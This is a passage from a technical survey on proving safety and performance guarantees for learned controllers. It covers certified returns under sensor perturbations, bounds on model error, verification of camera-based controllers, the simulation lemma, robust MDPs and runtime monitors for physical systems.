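Small changes in the equations can change whether a guarantee holds. One competition benchmark requires a controller to bring a pendulum into a target range within half a second. Three tools proved that it does so when the controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, supports only controllers that act continuously, and under that assumption it found a starting state from which the pendulum arrives too late. Both results are correct because they concern different systems. The benchmark also sets friction to zero and gravity to 1, compared with about 9.8 m/s² on Earth.

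The dynamics can also include human behaviour. In the competition's version of vertical collision avoidance, a pilot may respond to each recommendation with one of several accelerations. For one initial descent rate, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft avoids a near-collision over ten steps if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, and found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst one.

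Apart from software bugs and rounding errors, such a proof holds for every starting state, reading and disturbance that its equations allow, including those no test would try. Only measurements can support the claim that a real pilot responds within the listed range, or that a real aircraft turns at 3 degrees per second as soon as the system recommends it.

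## What can be proved when the dynamics are learned from data?

Some systems have no good equations. When a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block across a table, for example, the arm and the block keep making and breaking contact, which is hard to describe in a formula but easy to record. An engineer can fit a neural network to the recordings and run reachability analysis on it, but the resulting proof holds only for the network. Extending the proof to the block requires a limit on how far the network's predictions can differ from the block's motion, and methods with learned dynamics differ mostly in where they get that limit.

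### Certifying a return inside a learned model

The two-step example by Yang and colleagues, with an expected return of 6 and a certified floor of 4, uses a known transition rule, but their method, CAROL, is for environments where the rule is unknown. CAROL starts with a random policy, records some transitions and then repeats a cycle. It fits a network to model what follows from a state and an action, runs the policy in this model to produce practice data, and takes some actions in the environment to record more transitions. It then improves the policy on the practice data, with a penalty on the gap between the return of an ordinary rollout in the model and the lowest return it can prove under attack. The weight on the penalty rises whenever the gap exceeds an allowed amount $\Delta$.

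To prove its guarantee for one starting state, CAROL moves a box of states forward as in reachability analysis, with the learned model in place of the equations. At every step, it widens the new box by the measured model error $\varepsilon_E$ and adds the lowest possible reward to a running total.

CAROL averages these totals over many sampled starting states. It draws the environment's noise once per run and keeps it fixed while the adversary's choices vary, so the result is the worst case over attacks, averaged over the noise. This works only if the noise doesn't depend on the state or the action.

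Suppose CAROL had learned the example's transition rule to within 0.1 and knew the reward rule. The second state could then be as low as 1.4 instead of 1.5, and the second action as low as 0.9 instead of 1, so the floor would fall from 4 to 3.8. If the same task ran for ten steps, the floor would fall from 1,028 to about 825, because this policy doubles the state and any earlier error at each step.

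### What the experiments certified

Yang and colleagues trained CAROL on four MuJoCo environments, against perturbations of 0.075 on Hopper and HalfCheetah and 0.05 on Walker and Ant. For the main certificates, they reduced the perturbation to 1/255, which is 13 to 19 times smaller, because tight proofs over long runs are difficult. Even so, the certified return was no longer good by step 10 on Ant and step 20 on HalfCheetah, out of 1,000 steps in a full episode.

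CAROL's policies did well in full episodes, though no certificate covers those. On Ant, its policy earned a reward of 5,697 without an attack and 5,362 under an attack of size 0.05 that tries to change each action as much as possible. Under the same attack, the reward of the model-based algorithm CAROL builds on fell from 4,052 to 406.

A model trained alongside a policy might favour that policy. To compare methods fairly, Yang and colleagues trained five more models on rollouts from random policies and used them to certify every method. CAROL's certified returns were slightly lower than before but still consistently better than those of policies trained to limit the effect of a perturbation at each step. This is good evidence that CAROL's policies are easier to certify, but weaker evidence about their return in the environment. Random policies rarely make a body run, so a model trained on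 their rollouts can be inaccurate in the states that a running policy visits.

With the model error set to zero, certified returns rose and Walker could be certified over longer horizons, but the general trend stayed much the same. A good part of the loss on long runs therefore comes from the adversary's accumulated effect and the growing boxes, and a better model would not remove it.

### What CAROL's theorem subtracts

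The average that CAROL computes, $\hat{R}$, is not itself the guaranteed return. Theorem 1 in the paper says that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true worst-case return $R$ satisfies

$$R \;\ge\; \hat{R} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\delta}}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}}{N}} - \big(1-(1-\delta_E)^T\big)\,C.$$

The first subtraction accounts for sampling only $N$ runs, whose certified totals have variance $\mathrm{Var}$. Each plotted value uses 25 starting states, so at 95% confidence this subtraction is about 0.9 standard deviations of those totals.

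The second subtraction accounts for errors in the learned model. In the experiments, $\varepsilon_E$ covers 90% of prediction errors, so $\delta_E$ is 0.1. If each step independently has a 10% chance of a larger error, the chance of at least one in a run is 0.65 over 10 steps and 0.88 over 20. Reducing that chance to 0.05 over 20 steps would require an $\varepsilon_E$ that covers 99.74% of errors, which would make every box wider.

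$C$ is the most that larger errors can cost. The paper's appendix gives it as

$$C = L_r(1+L_\pi)\,d_E\,\frac{k^T+(1-k)T-1}{(1-k)^2}, \qquad k=L_E L_\pi.$$

Here $L_r$, $L_\pi$ and $L_E$ are Lipschitz constants, which bound how fast the reward, the policy and the learned model change with their inputs. The constant $d_E$ is the largest model error at any state and action. The proof assumes that $d_E$ exists, but no test set can establish its value, because the largest error may occur at an untested state and action.

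The formula for $k$ also omits the direct effect of an error in the state on the next state, since $L_E L_\pi$ includes only the effect through the action. For a policy that ignores its readings, $L_\pi$ is zero, so the formula implies that errors never carry over from one step to the next, which is false for a car whose offset grows by itself. Replacing $k$ with $L_E(1+L_\pi)$ fixes this. In the two-step example extended to ten steps, where all three Lipschitz constants are 1, the printed formula gives $C=90\,d_E$, but an error of $d_E$ at every step actually adds up to $2{,}026\,d_E$, exactly what the repaired formula gives. When $k$ is above 1, $C$ grows exponentially with the length of the run.

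The paper's plots show $\hat{R}$ divided by the horizon, before either subtraction. They are a fair way to compare policies, but the return that Theorem 1 guarantees is lower by an amount that depends on $C$.

Another problem is that the 90% applies to transitions held out from the recorded data, while the proof treats it as the chance of a small error at each step of a run under the strongest attack. An adversary may steer the policy to the states where the model is inaccurate. As with the car and the ditch, a model could pass every test on unattacked records and still be wrong about the one transition that matters under attack.

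### Where else a limit on the error can come from

A better error statement would cover every state and action that an attack could cause, including those not in the records. Deriving one from a finite set of records requires an assumption about how the true dynamics behave between the recorded points.

The simplest assumption is a Lipschitz constant $L$ for the true dynamics. Suppose the learned model has Lipschitz constant $\hat{L}$ and is wrong by at most $e$ on the recorded transitions, and every state and action of interest is within a distance $r$ of a recorded one. Moving from the recorded point to the point of interest changes the truth by at most $Lr$ and the prediction by at most $\hat{L}r$, so

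$$\text{error} \;\le\; e+(L+\hat{L})\,r.$$

Suppose a model fitted to the car with $g=1.4$ matches every record exactly and happens to be $s'=1.4s+a$. If we measure distance by the larger of the differences in offset and action, both Lipschitz constants are 2.4. If the records form a grid with spacing 0.02, every point is within 0.01 of a record, so the error is at most 0.048. The barrier proof still works because it tolerates errors up to 0.05. The grid needs about 5,500 records to cover the offsets and actions that can occur. The same method for a quadrotor with 12 state variables and 4 motor commands would need about $10^{27}$ records, even with only 50 points per variable.

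$L$ also has to come from outside the data, because the steepest change between recorded points gives only a lower bound on it. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) notes that an established method for computing reachable sets directly from data needs both $L$ and $r$ when the dynamics are nonlinear.

Gaussian process regression replaces the single constant with a local estimate. It fits a function to the data and gives a standard deviation at each point, which is small near the data and larger away from it. If the complexity of the true function is bounded, that function lies within a fixed number of standard deviations of the fit with high probability. *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2020) divides the safe set into cells and uses such error bounds to bound the probability that the system stays safe.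 The constants in the error bound are hard to determine, and *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2022) derives limits for them so that the bound can be used in a proof.

Conformal prediction replaces the assumption about the function with one about the data. An engineer computes a score, such as the largest prediction error, for each of a set of calibration runs that were not used to fit the model. With 99 calibration runs, a new run's score will be no higher than the 95th smallest calibration score with probability at least 95%. This requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, which roughly means that nobody could pick it out if it were shuffled in among them.

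*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) combines such limits with reachability analysis. The method fits a network to the dynamics, widens its prediction at each step by the conformal limit and checks that the reachable sets avoid the unsafe states. The dynamics may be random and need not be smooth. Each run is scored by its largest weighted step error, so a single probability covers all the steps, whereas CAROL multiplies a 90% probability by itself at every step. Ma and colleagues also train the policy to lengthen the horizon over which they can prove safety. In seven tasks, including driving and drone control, they report the strongest provable guarantees among the methods they compared.

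Exchangeability is easy to lose because training changes the policy and therefore the states it visits, so calibration has to come after the last policy change. Ma and colleagues' policies see the true state. If an adversary could instead falsify the state readings, the calibration runs would have to include its attacks, and switching to a different attack later would invalidate the limit.

*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* reduces the dependence on the policy by calibrating the prediction error of a least-squares model and then propagating zonotopes. Starting states and the controller affect the prediction error only to the extent that the model is wrong, whereas a bound calibrated directly on reachable sets depends on both. *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2025) calibrates the mismatch between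 model and robot over segments of a trajectory to bound the robot's average distance from a reference path. This also requires exchangeable scores and a policy that tracks the path better than a reference controller that makes different runs converge.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead keeps rollouts in the model inside a region where the model is sufficiently certain, and lets the region grow as data accumulate. On CartPole, a check with 32 random actions at each grid state found no one-step error above 0.01 inside the region for any of the first five models in training. The check relied on a simulator that could supply the true next state everywhere, which isn't available for a physical robot.

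### Proofs that take the network as the truth

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, leave out model error and assume that the dynamics are a known, deterministic ReLU network. Unrolling the policy and the dynamics for $K$ steps then gives one deep network, and a standard verifier can bound its output. They train the policy to be verifiably safe for one step, then two, and so on, and store the starting regions that came close to failing. When one policy couldn't cover every start, they trained up to four and chose among them by starting state.

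The safety proofs covered 80 steps in a lane-following task, 50 steps in three tasks with obstacles, and 15 steps for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. For policies from five other training methods, no proof covered more than 14 steps. In lane following, one of those methods produced a policy that was safe from 99.9% of sampled starts over 500 steps, yet a verifier could confirm safety from every start for only 7 steps. The policy with the longer proof earned a lower reward in that task, 214 against 383. In the other tasks, the rewards were similar.

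The 80 steps are steps of the network, and the guarantee has no term for the difference between the network and a car. Shen and Chou state the same limitation for the learned models they use to plan block-pushing and drone flights, and they suggest adding conformal error bounds.

Shen and Chou also train the dynamics model itself with a penalty on the size of its reachable sets. In 1,000 test cases per task, this made the sets much tighter, with only slightly worse predictions. But the penalty favors a model in which disturbances die away, and if disturbances grow in the real system, a tight set will miss states that the system can reach. They compared the sets with samples propagated through the true dynamics and found them close. This is reassuring for their tasks, but a comparison with samples doesn't prove a bound.

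| Source of the error limit | What it covers | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test data, as in CAROL | 90% of predictions on similar data | Attacked runs resemble the test data |
| Lipschitz constants | Every point near a record | The true constant is known, and the records are dense |
| Gaussian process | Every point, loosely where data are scarce | The true function is no more complicated than assumed |
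| Conformal calibration | A new run, with a stated probability | The new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs |
| None | Nothing outside the network | The network is the environment |

### When the policy sees through a camera

All these methods treat the policy's input as the state, sometimes with a small error added. A policy that sees camera images needs a second model, one that describes which images each state can produce. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) writes the loop as

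$$x_{k+1}=D\big(x_k,\,C(P(x_k,e_k))\big),$$

where $P$ is the camera, $C$ the controller, $D$ the dynamics and $e_k$ the surroundings at step $k$. $D$ may be a short equation. For $P$, according to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), no established method exists that can describe the range of images a real system might meet. A box around each pixel value covers sensor noise but not a skid mark or a change in the light.

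The usual remedy is to train a network to generate the images. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) did this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* for an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. They took 10,000 images from a flight simulator along a 200-metre stretch of one runway and shrank each to 8 by 16 pixels. Their generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading and two numbers that represent other variation, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. Joining the generator to the controller gives a network with four inputs instead of 128, which existing tools can verify.

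The verification splits the aircraft's states into 16,384 cells, bounds the steering command in each one and moves the cells forward with two equations of motion. An aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error is guaranteed to stay on the runway. If its initial heading error is below 10 degrees, it is also guaranteed to reach a region near the centreline within 16 seconds and remain there.

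The guarantee applies only to images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues therefore measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image in the generator's range. This exposed a bad generator that drew only the gaps between the dashes. Such a generator can make a proof easier because it produces fewer images, which narrows the range of steering commands. Even the good generator doesn't reproduce the training images exactly. Katz and colleagues also cut the range of its two extra inputs from $\pm1$ to $\pm0.8$ because it drew flawed images near the edges of the original range. The measure can't detect conditions missing from the training images, such as rain, dusk or another runway.

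Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, remove the image generator's extra inputs, so each state gives exactly one image. They also train the generator to match the controller's response to the real image, with most weight on the pixels that affect the action. On a simulated braking car and three simple control tasks, the computed margins of safety were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with the extra inputs, and the generated images were closer to the camera's.

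In the setting Geng and colleagues study, the camera image depends only on the state, so generating a single image per state loses nothing. On a road where the same position looks different at noon and in the evening, such a generator would omit that variation, and the margins would be narrower partly because of the omission. As Geng and colleagues say, the reachable sets are sound for the loop with the generated camera.

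In *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022) use a simulator that provides the true state instead of a generator. They split the policy into a network $g$, which estimates the positions of other vehicles from an image, and a second network that chooses an action from the estimate. They can check the estimates during training because a simulator, or a carefully logged test drive, supplies the true positions. The approach is named for this partial supervision.

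To certify a perturbation size, the method bounds the estimates $g$ could produce from the perturbed image, and then the actions the second network could take on those estimates. It then searches every run these actions could cause, much as CROP-LoRE does, and certification fails as soon as any branch reaches a collision or comes too close to another vehicle. The search explored less than 5% of the possible action sequences at short horizons and fewer than one in 100,000 at 15 steps, the longest horizon tested. Policies with no adversarial training got no meaningful certificates. The most balanced results came from a training method that trained the whole policy against attacks and also trained $g$ separately to estimate positions under attack.

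Like CROP-LoRE, the method needs a simulator that it can reset to earlier states. The certificate covers only small changes to the simulator's images, not the difference between a simulated road and a photographed one.

### Learned models compared with equations

Assuming the form of the dynamics equation can greatly reduce the data needed for a proof. Suppose the engineer assumes that the car obeys $s'=gs+a$ but doesn't know $g$. She sets the steering to zero and sees the offset go from 0.5 to 0.7, with each measurement accurate to 0.01. Then $g$ is at most $0.71/0.49$, which is just under the 1.45 at which the barrier proof stops working. This one transition is enough to prove the car safe forever, whereas the Lipschitz argument needed 5,500. The rest of the information comes from the form of the equation, which may be wrong. For example, the tyres might lose grip beyond an offset of 0.8,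 which a grid of 5,500 records would reveal but this single transition would not.

The dynamics of a block pushed across a table, or of a camera image, have no known functional form, and a learned model is often the only one available. That model can be trusted only near its training data, and an adversary has an incentive to push the system away from that data.

Engineers also have to check the two kinds of model differently. They can measure the lane equation's one parameter on its own. A network's weights have no separate physical meaning, so the only check is to compare its predictions with outcomes over as much of the state space as is practical. However, testing a network on held-out data routinely produces an error figure, which the equations in verification benchmarks usually lack.

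Proofs are not clearly easier with learned models than with known equations, or the reverse. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik replaced the known equations of their test systems with ReLU networks so that a standard verifier could process the whole loop. In Shen and Chou's drone tests, making the run five times as long increased the volume of the reachable sets from 1.3 to 1.9 times the sampled volume for a learned model that predicts one step at a time. For a neural controller in continuous time, the ratio rose from 1.9 to 18.6, counting only the sets that stayed finite. The learned model's test was easier, though, because it followed a fixed plan of actions with no controller reacting to the state. A learned model also makes the proof harder in one respect, because a valid error limit has to widen the set at every step.

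Katz et al. and Geng et al. combine equations for the vehicle's motion with a neural network for its camera. An engineer can then check the speed and steering geometry with ordinary measurements and reserve the more demanding data collection for the images.

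## How does an error in the model weaken the guarantee?

Every dynamics model is at least slightly wrong, because even careful measurements, such as those of a car's speed and steering geometry, leave some error. How much this weakens a trajectory guarantee depends on how the error accumulates over a run and on whether the run reaches the states where the model is least accurate.

### The simulation lemma

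Kearns and Singh introduced the standard bound, the simulation lemma, in 2002. It concerns one policy run in two environments, here the real one and its model. It assumes that for every state and action, the total variation distance between their next-state distributions is at most $\varepsilon$, and that both environments give the same rewards, which lie between 0 and $R$.

Let $V(s)$ be the return from state $s$ in the environment and $\hat{V}(s)$ the return in the model. Each is the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the average return from the next state. The immediate rewards cancel, which leaves

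$$V(s)-\hat{V}(s)=\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{p}[\hat{V}(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat{p}}[\hat{V}(s')]\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[V(s')-\hat{V}(s')\big],$$

where $p$ gives the next states in the environment and $\hat{p}$ those in the model. The first bracket compares two averages of the same function, whose values lie between 0 and $R/(1-\gamma)$. Moving a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability from the best next state to the worst changes such an average by at most $\varepsilon R/(1-\gamma)$. If $D$ is the largest difference between $V$ and $\hat{V}$ at any state, the last term is at most $\gamma D$. So $D\le\gamma\varepsilon R/(1-\gamma)+\gamma D$, and therefore

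$$D\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon R}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the return is at most $100R$. A model error of $\varepsilon=0.001$ can reduce the guaranteed return by $9.9R$, and an error of 0.01 can reduce it by $99R$, which is almost all of it.

The second figure is too pessimistic. The derivation charges for a misplaced share $\varepsilon$ at every step, as if all the probability were still in the right place, and over many steps the charges add up to more than the whole. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track how much the two state distributions still overlap, which is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$ after $t$ steps. This is the side-by-side argument used earlier for altered actions, with model error as the cause of the divergence. It gives

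$$D\;\le\;\frac{R}{1-\gamma}-\frac{R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

| Transition error $\varepsilon$ | Loss allowed by the original lemma | Loss allowed by the tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $9.9R$ | $9.0R$ |
| 0.01 | $99R$ | $49.7R$ |
| 0.1 | $990R$ (more than the maximum) | $90.8R$ |

No bound that uses only $\varepsilon$, $\gamma$ and $R$ can be tighter. Lobel and Parr show this with two environments. In one, a state gives reward $R$ at every step forever. In the other, each step has probability $\varepsilon$ of moving permanently to a state that gives no reward. The error has the same effect on expected return as lowering the discount factor from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-\varepsilon)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50.

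Errors in the reward weaken the guarantee much less than errors in the transitions. If every predicted reward is off by $0.01R$ but the transitions are correct, the predicted return is off by at most $R$.

The lemma also applies to attacks, because a policy that acts on an adversary's false readings is just another policy in the same environment. If a calculation in the model certifies a worst-case return of $60R$ and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the worst-case return in the environment is at least $51R$. The loss can be larger when the model is used to choose the policy, because the model can overestimate the return of the chosen policy and underestimate that of the best one. Lobel and Parr therefore allow for twice the loss, or $18R$ in this case.

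Total variation distance is as poor a measure for deterministic dynamics as it was for deterministic policies, because any wrong prediction, however close, has a distance of 1 from the truth. For a physical system, one usually needs a bound on how far the prediction is from the true state.

### Errors that fade and errors that grow

In the lane example with $g=1.4$, the closed loop multiplies the offset by 0.9 at each step, and the sensor error adds at most 0.05, so the offset stays below 0.5. If the true value of $g$ is higher than the engineer measured by $\Delta$, the long-run limit on the offset rises to $0.05/(0.1-\Delta)$.

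| Error in $g$ | Closed-loop factor | Long-run limit on the offset | Step at which the offset can reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.5 | Never |
| 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.625 | Never |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.0 | Never |
| 0.06 | 0.96 | 1.25 | 40 |
| 0.08 | 0.98 | 2.5 | 26 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | None | 20 |

An error of 0.05 in $g$, less than 4% of its value, doubles the limit and uses up the whole safety margin. An error of 0.1 removes the limit. Errors in the other direction do no harm here. For example, if $g$ is really 1.3, the offset stays below 0.25.

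The same arithmetic works for any prediction error of up to $d$ per step, whatever its cause. If the closed loop multiplies differences by 0.9 at each step, the errors add up to at most $10d$, however long the run. If it multiplies them by 1.2, they can add up to $187d$ after 20 steps and about $45{,}000d$ after 50. So a policy that pulls the system back towards its target keeps model errors from compounding.

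But the factor of 0.9 also comes from the model, so a proof that errors fade must hold for every $g$ that the measurements allow, not only for the measured value.

### Why an average error is not enough

The bound on the error can come from data, an assumption or physics, and many methods mix these, as CAROL (Yang et al.) does. For example, an engineer might use physics to show that passengers and luggage can change $g$ only between 1.35 and 1.44. This bound would hold in untested states and limit the offset to 0.83, but it would leave out any effect the engineer hadn't thought of.

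A bound on model error estimated from data usually applies to the average over the recorded transitions, whereas the simulation lemma requires a bound at every state and action. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma for average errors, which adds a term for how much the new policy differs from the policy that collected the data.

A model's average error can rise when a new policy visits different states from those in the records. Suppose the car was near the edge of its lane in 1% of the records, and the model has a total variation error of 0.5 there and is perfect everywhere else. Its average error on the records is only 0.005. Under a new policy that spends half its time at the edge, the same model has an average error of 0.25, fifty times as large.

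Optimization makes this worse even when nobody intends harm. Suppose 100 policies would all earn 50 in the environment, and the model's estimates of their returns have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The policy that looks best will, on average, have an estimated return of about 62.5 but still earn 50. Each estimate is unbiased, but picking the highest one favours policies whose returns the model overestimates.

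An adversary selects for errors that hurt the policy, as in the case of the car and the ditch.

More data from the old policy doesn't fix this, since it mostly repeats the same states. One can instead change the model's training objective. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that progress has to come from this change, because better analysis can't improve the lemma's dependence on the horizon. It proposes a minimax objective, which minimizes a worst-case loss instead of an average one.

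### Wrong parameters, wrong noise and missing variables

The same average prediction error can have causes that do very different amounts of damage.

A wrong parameter causes the same error whenever the system is in the same situation. Suppose a constant error moves the car 0.05 to the left at each step, and the controller removes 10% of the existing offset per step (a closed-loop factor of 0.9). The offset grows to 0.5. If the errors are instead random with a standard deviation of 0.05, they partly cancel, and the typical offset is about 0.11. An engineer who treats a fixed error as noise therefore underestimates its effect by a factor of more than four. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022) models parameter errors and noise separately, and in its experiments, controllers that allow for uncertain parameters are more robust when those parameters change.

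The model can also assume the wrong shape for the noise distribution. If wind gusts follow a Gaussian distribution, a gust of more than four standard deviations happens about once in 16,000 steps. If the engineer knows only the standard deviation, such a gust could happen as often as once in 16 steps. The difference would hardly change the average return, but a proof that the car almost never hits the wall depends on how often such gusts happen.

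When the model leaves out a variable, no choice of parameters makes it correct. Suppose $g$ is 1.4 on a dry road and 1.7 on ice, and the model doesn't include the road surface. If a tenth of the records come from ice and the offsets are similar on both surfaces, a least-squares fit gives $g=1.43$. Because this is below 1.45, the barrier proof succeeds and the car appears safe forever. But a car that reaches a patch of ice with an offset just under 0.5 can pass the limit in three steps. The fit is accurate on average, and more data in the same proportions would only make the engineer more confident in it.

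### Building the error into the proof

The simplest remedy, already used with learned models, is to widen the reachable set at every step by the largest possible prediction error. The barrier proof for the lane example holds for errors of up to 0.05 per step, but the method can't establish whether the actual car stays within that limit.

One can also add noise to the model. Charvet, Jensen and Murray-Smith (2021), in *Learning Robust Controllers via Probabilistic Model-Based Policy Search*, fit a Gaussian process to recorded transitions and keep its estimated noise at or above a floor $\sigma$. They argue that if a change of size $\delta$ in the physical parameters moves the next state by at most $K\delta$, the floor covers changes of up to $\sigma/K$. Estimating $K$ requires versions of the system with different parameters, which an engineer may not have.

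Their proof subtracts the noise bound where the triangle inequality would add it. It also covers only a single step, so it doesn't account for a fixed error that pushes the same way throughout a run. The argument is better taken as a reason to try the method than as a guarantee. In their pendulum experiments, a floor of 0.1 raised the median return under the strongest perturbation from −538 to −420. Without a perturbation, the floor had almost no effect on the median, but the standard deviation fell from 1,736 to 26 because all ten training runs succeeded with the floor. A higher floor makes the predicted trajectories spread out more, and doubling it to 0.2 brought no consistent further gain.

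A more exact remedy is a robust Markov decision process, which gives each state and action a set of possible next-state distributions instead of a single one. An interval Markov decision process defines this set by a lower and an upper limit on each transition probability. The worst-case return is then a minimum over both these distributions and the adversary's readings at every step.

In the three-state car example, suppose an engineer has made the car hold its course at the edge 100 times, and it fell into the ditch 10 times. Hoeffding's inequality then puts $q$, the chance of a fall, below 0.222 with 95% confidence. The worst-case return from the middle, over all $q$ up to that limit, is 3.50. After 10,000 trials with 1,000 falls, the limit on $q$ is 0.112 and the guaranteed return is 4.98. If the engineer knew that $q$ was exactly 0.1, the guaranteed return would be 5, because the adversary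 would then do best to report "edge" every time. Shrinking the gap between the observed rate of falls and the limit to a tenth of its size takes a hundred times as much data.

*Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023) computes such intervals from samples for systems with continuous states, without assuming Gaussian noise. The confidence level covers all the intervals together, so it doesn't shrink as the horizon grows. If the resulting policy isn't provably good enough, the method collects more samples to narrow the intervals. However, dividing a continuous space into regions produces large models, with up to hundreds of millions of transitions.

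Estimating each transition probability separately also wastes data when several probabilities share a cause. If the same wind blows along a whole road, a transition recorded at one end contains information about the other end. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) puts the uncertainty on the shared parameters instead of on individual transitions, which gave substantially stronger certified guarantees in its experiments. However, the engineer has to know which transitions share a parameter, and the assumption of a shared wind would be wrong if one end of the road were sheltered.

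Another kind of set, called an ambiguity set, contains every distribution within a certain distance of the estimated one. The guarantee depends on the set's shape as well as its size. If the set allows a total variation error of 0.01, including on transitions with zero estimated probability, the three-state car can go from the middle of its lane straight into the ditch with probability 0.01 at each step. The return guaranteed without an attack then falls from 10 to 9.17. If the set excludes transitions with zero estimated probability, the guarantee stays at 10. *Data-driven Interval MDP for Robust Control Synthesis* (2024) uses both ordinary intervals and an ambiguity set with a particular structure for systems with additive noise.

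Most of these methods let the worst-case distribution change from one step to the next, even when the real uncertainty is about one fixed number. This makes the calculation tractable and the result safe, though sometimes lower than necessary.

### Checking the model while the system runs

An engineer who can't rule out model error in advance can use a monitor to check for it during operation. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) generates these monitors automatically, with a proof that each one checks the right condition. Its running example is a water tank with a valve. The model requires the controller to act at least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds and never to choose an inflow above $(m-x)/\varepsilon$, where $x$ is the level and $m$ the maximum. A proof shows that the tank then never overflows.

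ModelPlex checks the conditions that the safety proof relies on, because monitoring only for overflow would detect the failure too late to prevent it. A controller monitor checks each valve setting before it takes effect and replaces a forbidden one with a safe default. A model monitor compares each measured water level with the level that the equations predict. As long as both checks pass, the model allows the run, so the safety proof applies to it.

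The model monitor can still react too late. Suppose a tank with a capacity of 10 litres contains 9, and the controller acts once a second. The model allows an inflow of 1 litre per second. If the valve lets through 10% more than its setting, 1.1 litres flow in and the tank overflows before the next check. ModelPlex therefore has a prediction monitor, which considers all deviations up to a stated size before it accepts a setting. With an allowance of 10%, it would limit the setting to about 0.9 litres per second. The guarantee again depends on a number that someone has to supply, in this case the allowance, and Mitsch and Platzer say that no safety guarantee is possible if the real system may be arbitrarily far from the model.

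Monitors also have to work with imperfect sensors. In the lane example, suppose the model has $g=1.4$, the true value is 1.7, and the sensor always reads 0.1 too low. A monitor that compares successive readings has to allow for an error of 0.1 in each, so it accepts a mismatch of up to $0.1 + 1.4 \times 0.1 = 0.24$. The mismatch first exceeds that at step 9, when the offset is 1.04. A monitor that is given the car's exact starting offset of 0, and carries the model's prediction forward from there, detects a contradiction at step 5, when the offset is only 0.37.

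*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends ModelPlex to uncertain sensors and to actuators that don't do exactly what the controller commands, and proves when a fallback controller can restore safety. The fallback can always recover from a bad command by replacing it before it has any physical effect. A deviation from the modeled physics shows up only after it happens, and the theorem for that case has the fallback act from the state before the violation, which in practice has already passed. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) carries the proofs down to the executable program and tests the result on robot hardware. The main thing left unproved is whether the physical environment matches the model.

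When the model is probabilistic, a monitor has to accumulate evidence over multiple transitions, because unlikely transitions sometimes happen even if the model is right. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, describe this as betting against the model. The monitor starts with one unit of money and bets all of it on each transition, at odds that can't make a profit on average under any distribution in the model's set. If it raises an alarm when the money reaches 20 units, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however long the run.

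In one example, an agent moves along a line of cells, and the model says that an intended move succeeds with probability between 0.65 and 0.85. Wind makes the actual probability 0.95 for moves to the right and 0.55 for moves to the left. One allowed bet on a move to the right returns 1.1 times the stake if the move succeeds and 0.4 times if it fails. At a success probability of 0.85, the highest the model allows, the average return is $0.85\times1.1+0.15\times0.4=0.995$ times the stake. In the wind it is 1.065 times the stake. If the agent always moves right, the alarm comes after about 67 steps.

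How soon a monitor detects an error depends mostly on what it measures. Kurečka and colleagues use an agent that chooses to move left 90% of the time on a line of 13 cells.

| What the monitor uses | Steps until the alarm |
|---|---|
| The true wind, known in advance | About 130 |
| The agent's coordinates | About 350 |
| Only how probable the model considered each outcome | About 1,200 |
| A separate estimate for every cell and action | About 2,100 |

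If the agent moves left and right equally often, the third kind of monitor never detects the wind, because moves to the right succeed more often than the model predicts, moves to the left succeed less often, and the two errors cancel. The monitor that uses coordinates works only if someone guessed that position might matter, which is hard to do when nobody knew the model was missing a variable.

A delay of a few hundred steps may be acceptable for a delivery robot that gradually wears out, but not for a car that leaves its lane at step 9. Every monitor also observes only the transitions that happen, so it can't raise an alarm about a dangerous transition until the system takes it.

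Monitoring the safety certificate directly can avoid alarms about harmless errors. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this for random systems in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*. Their certificate is a function $B$ that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state and doesn't rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, a run that starts at $x_0$ stays safe with probability at least $1-B(x_0)$. The monitor bets against the third condition, so it gains money whenever $B$ rises. It needs no dynamics model and is meant to detect only those errors in the dynamics that make $B$ rise on average.

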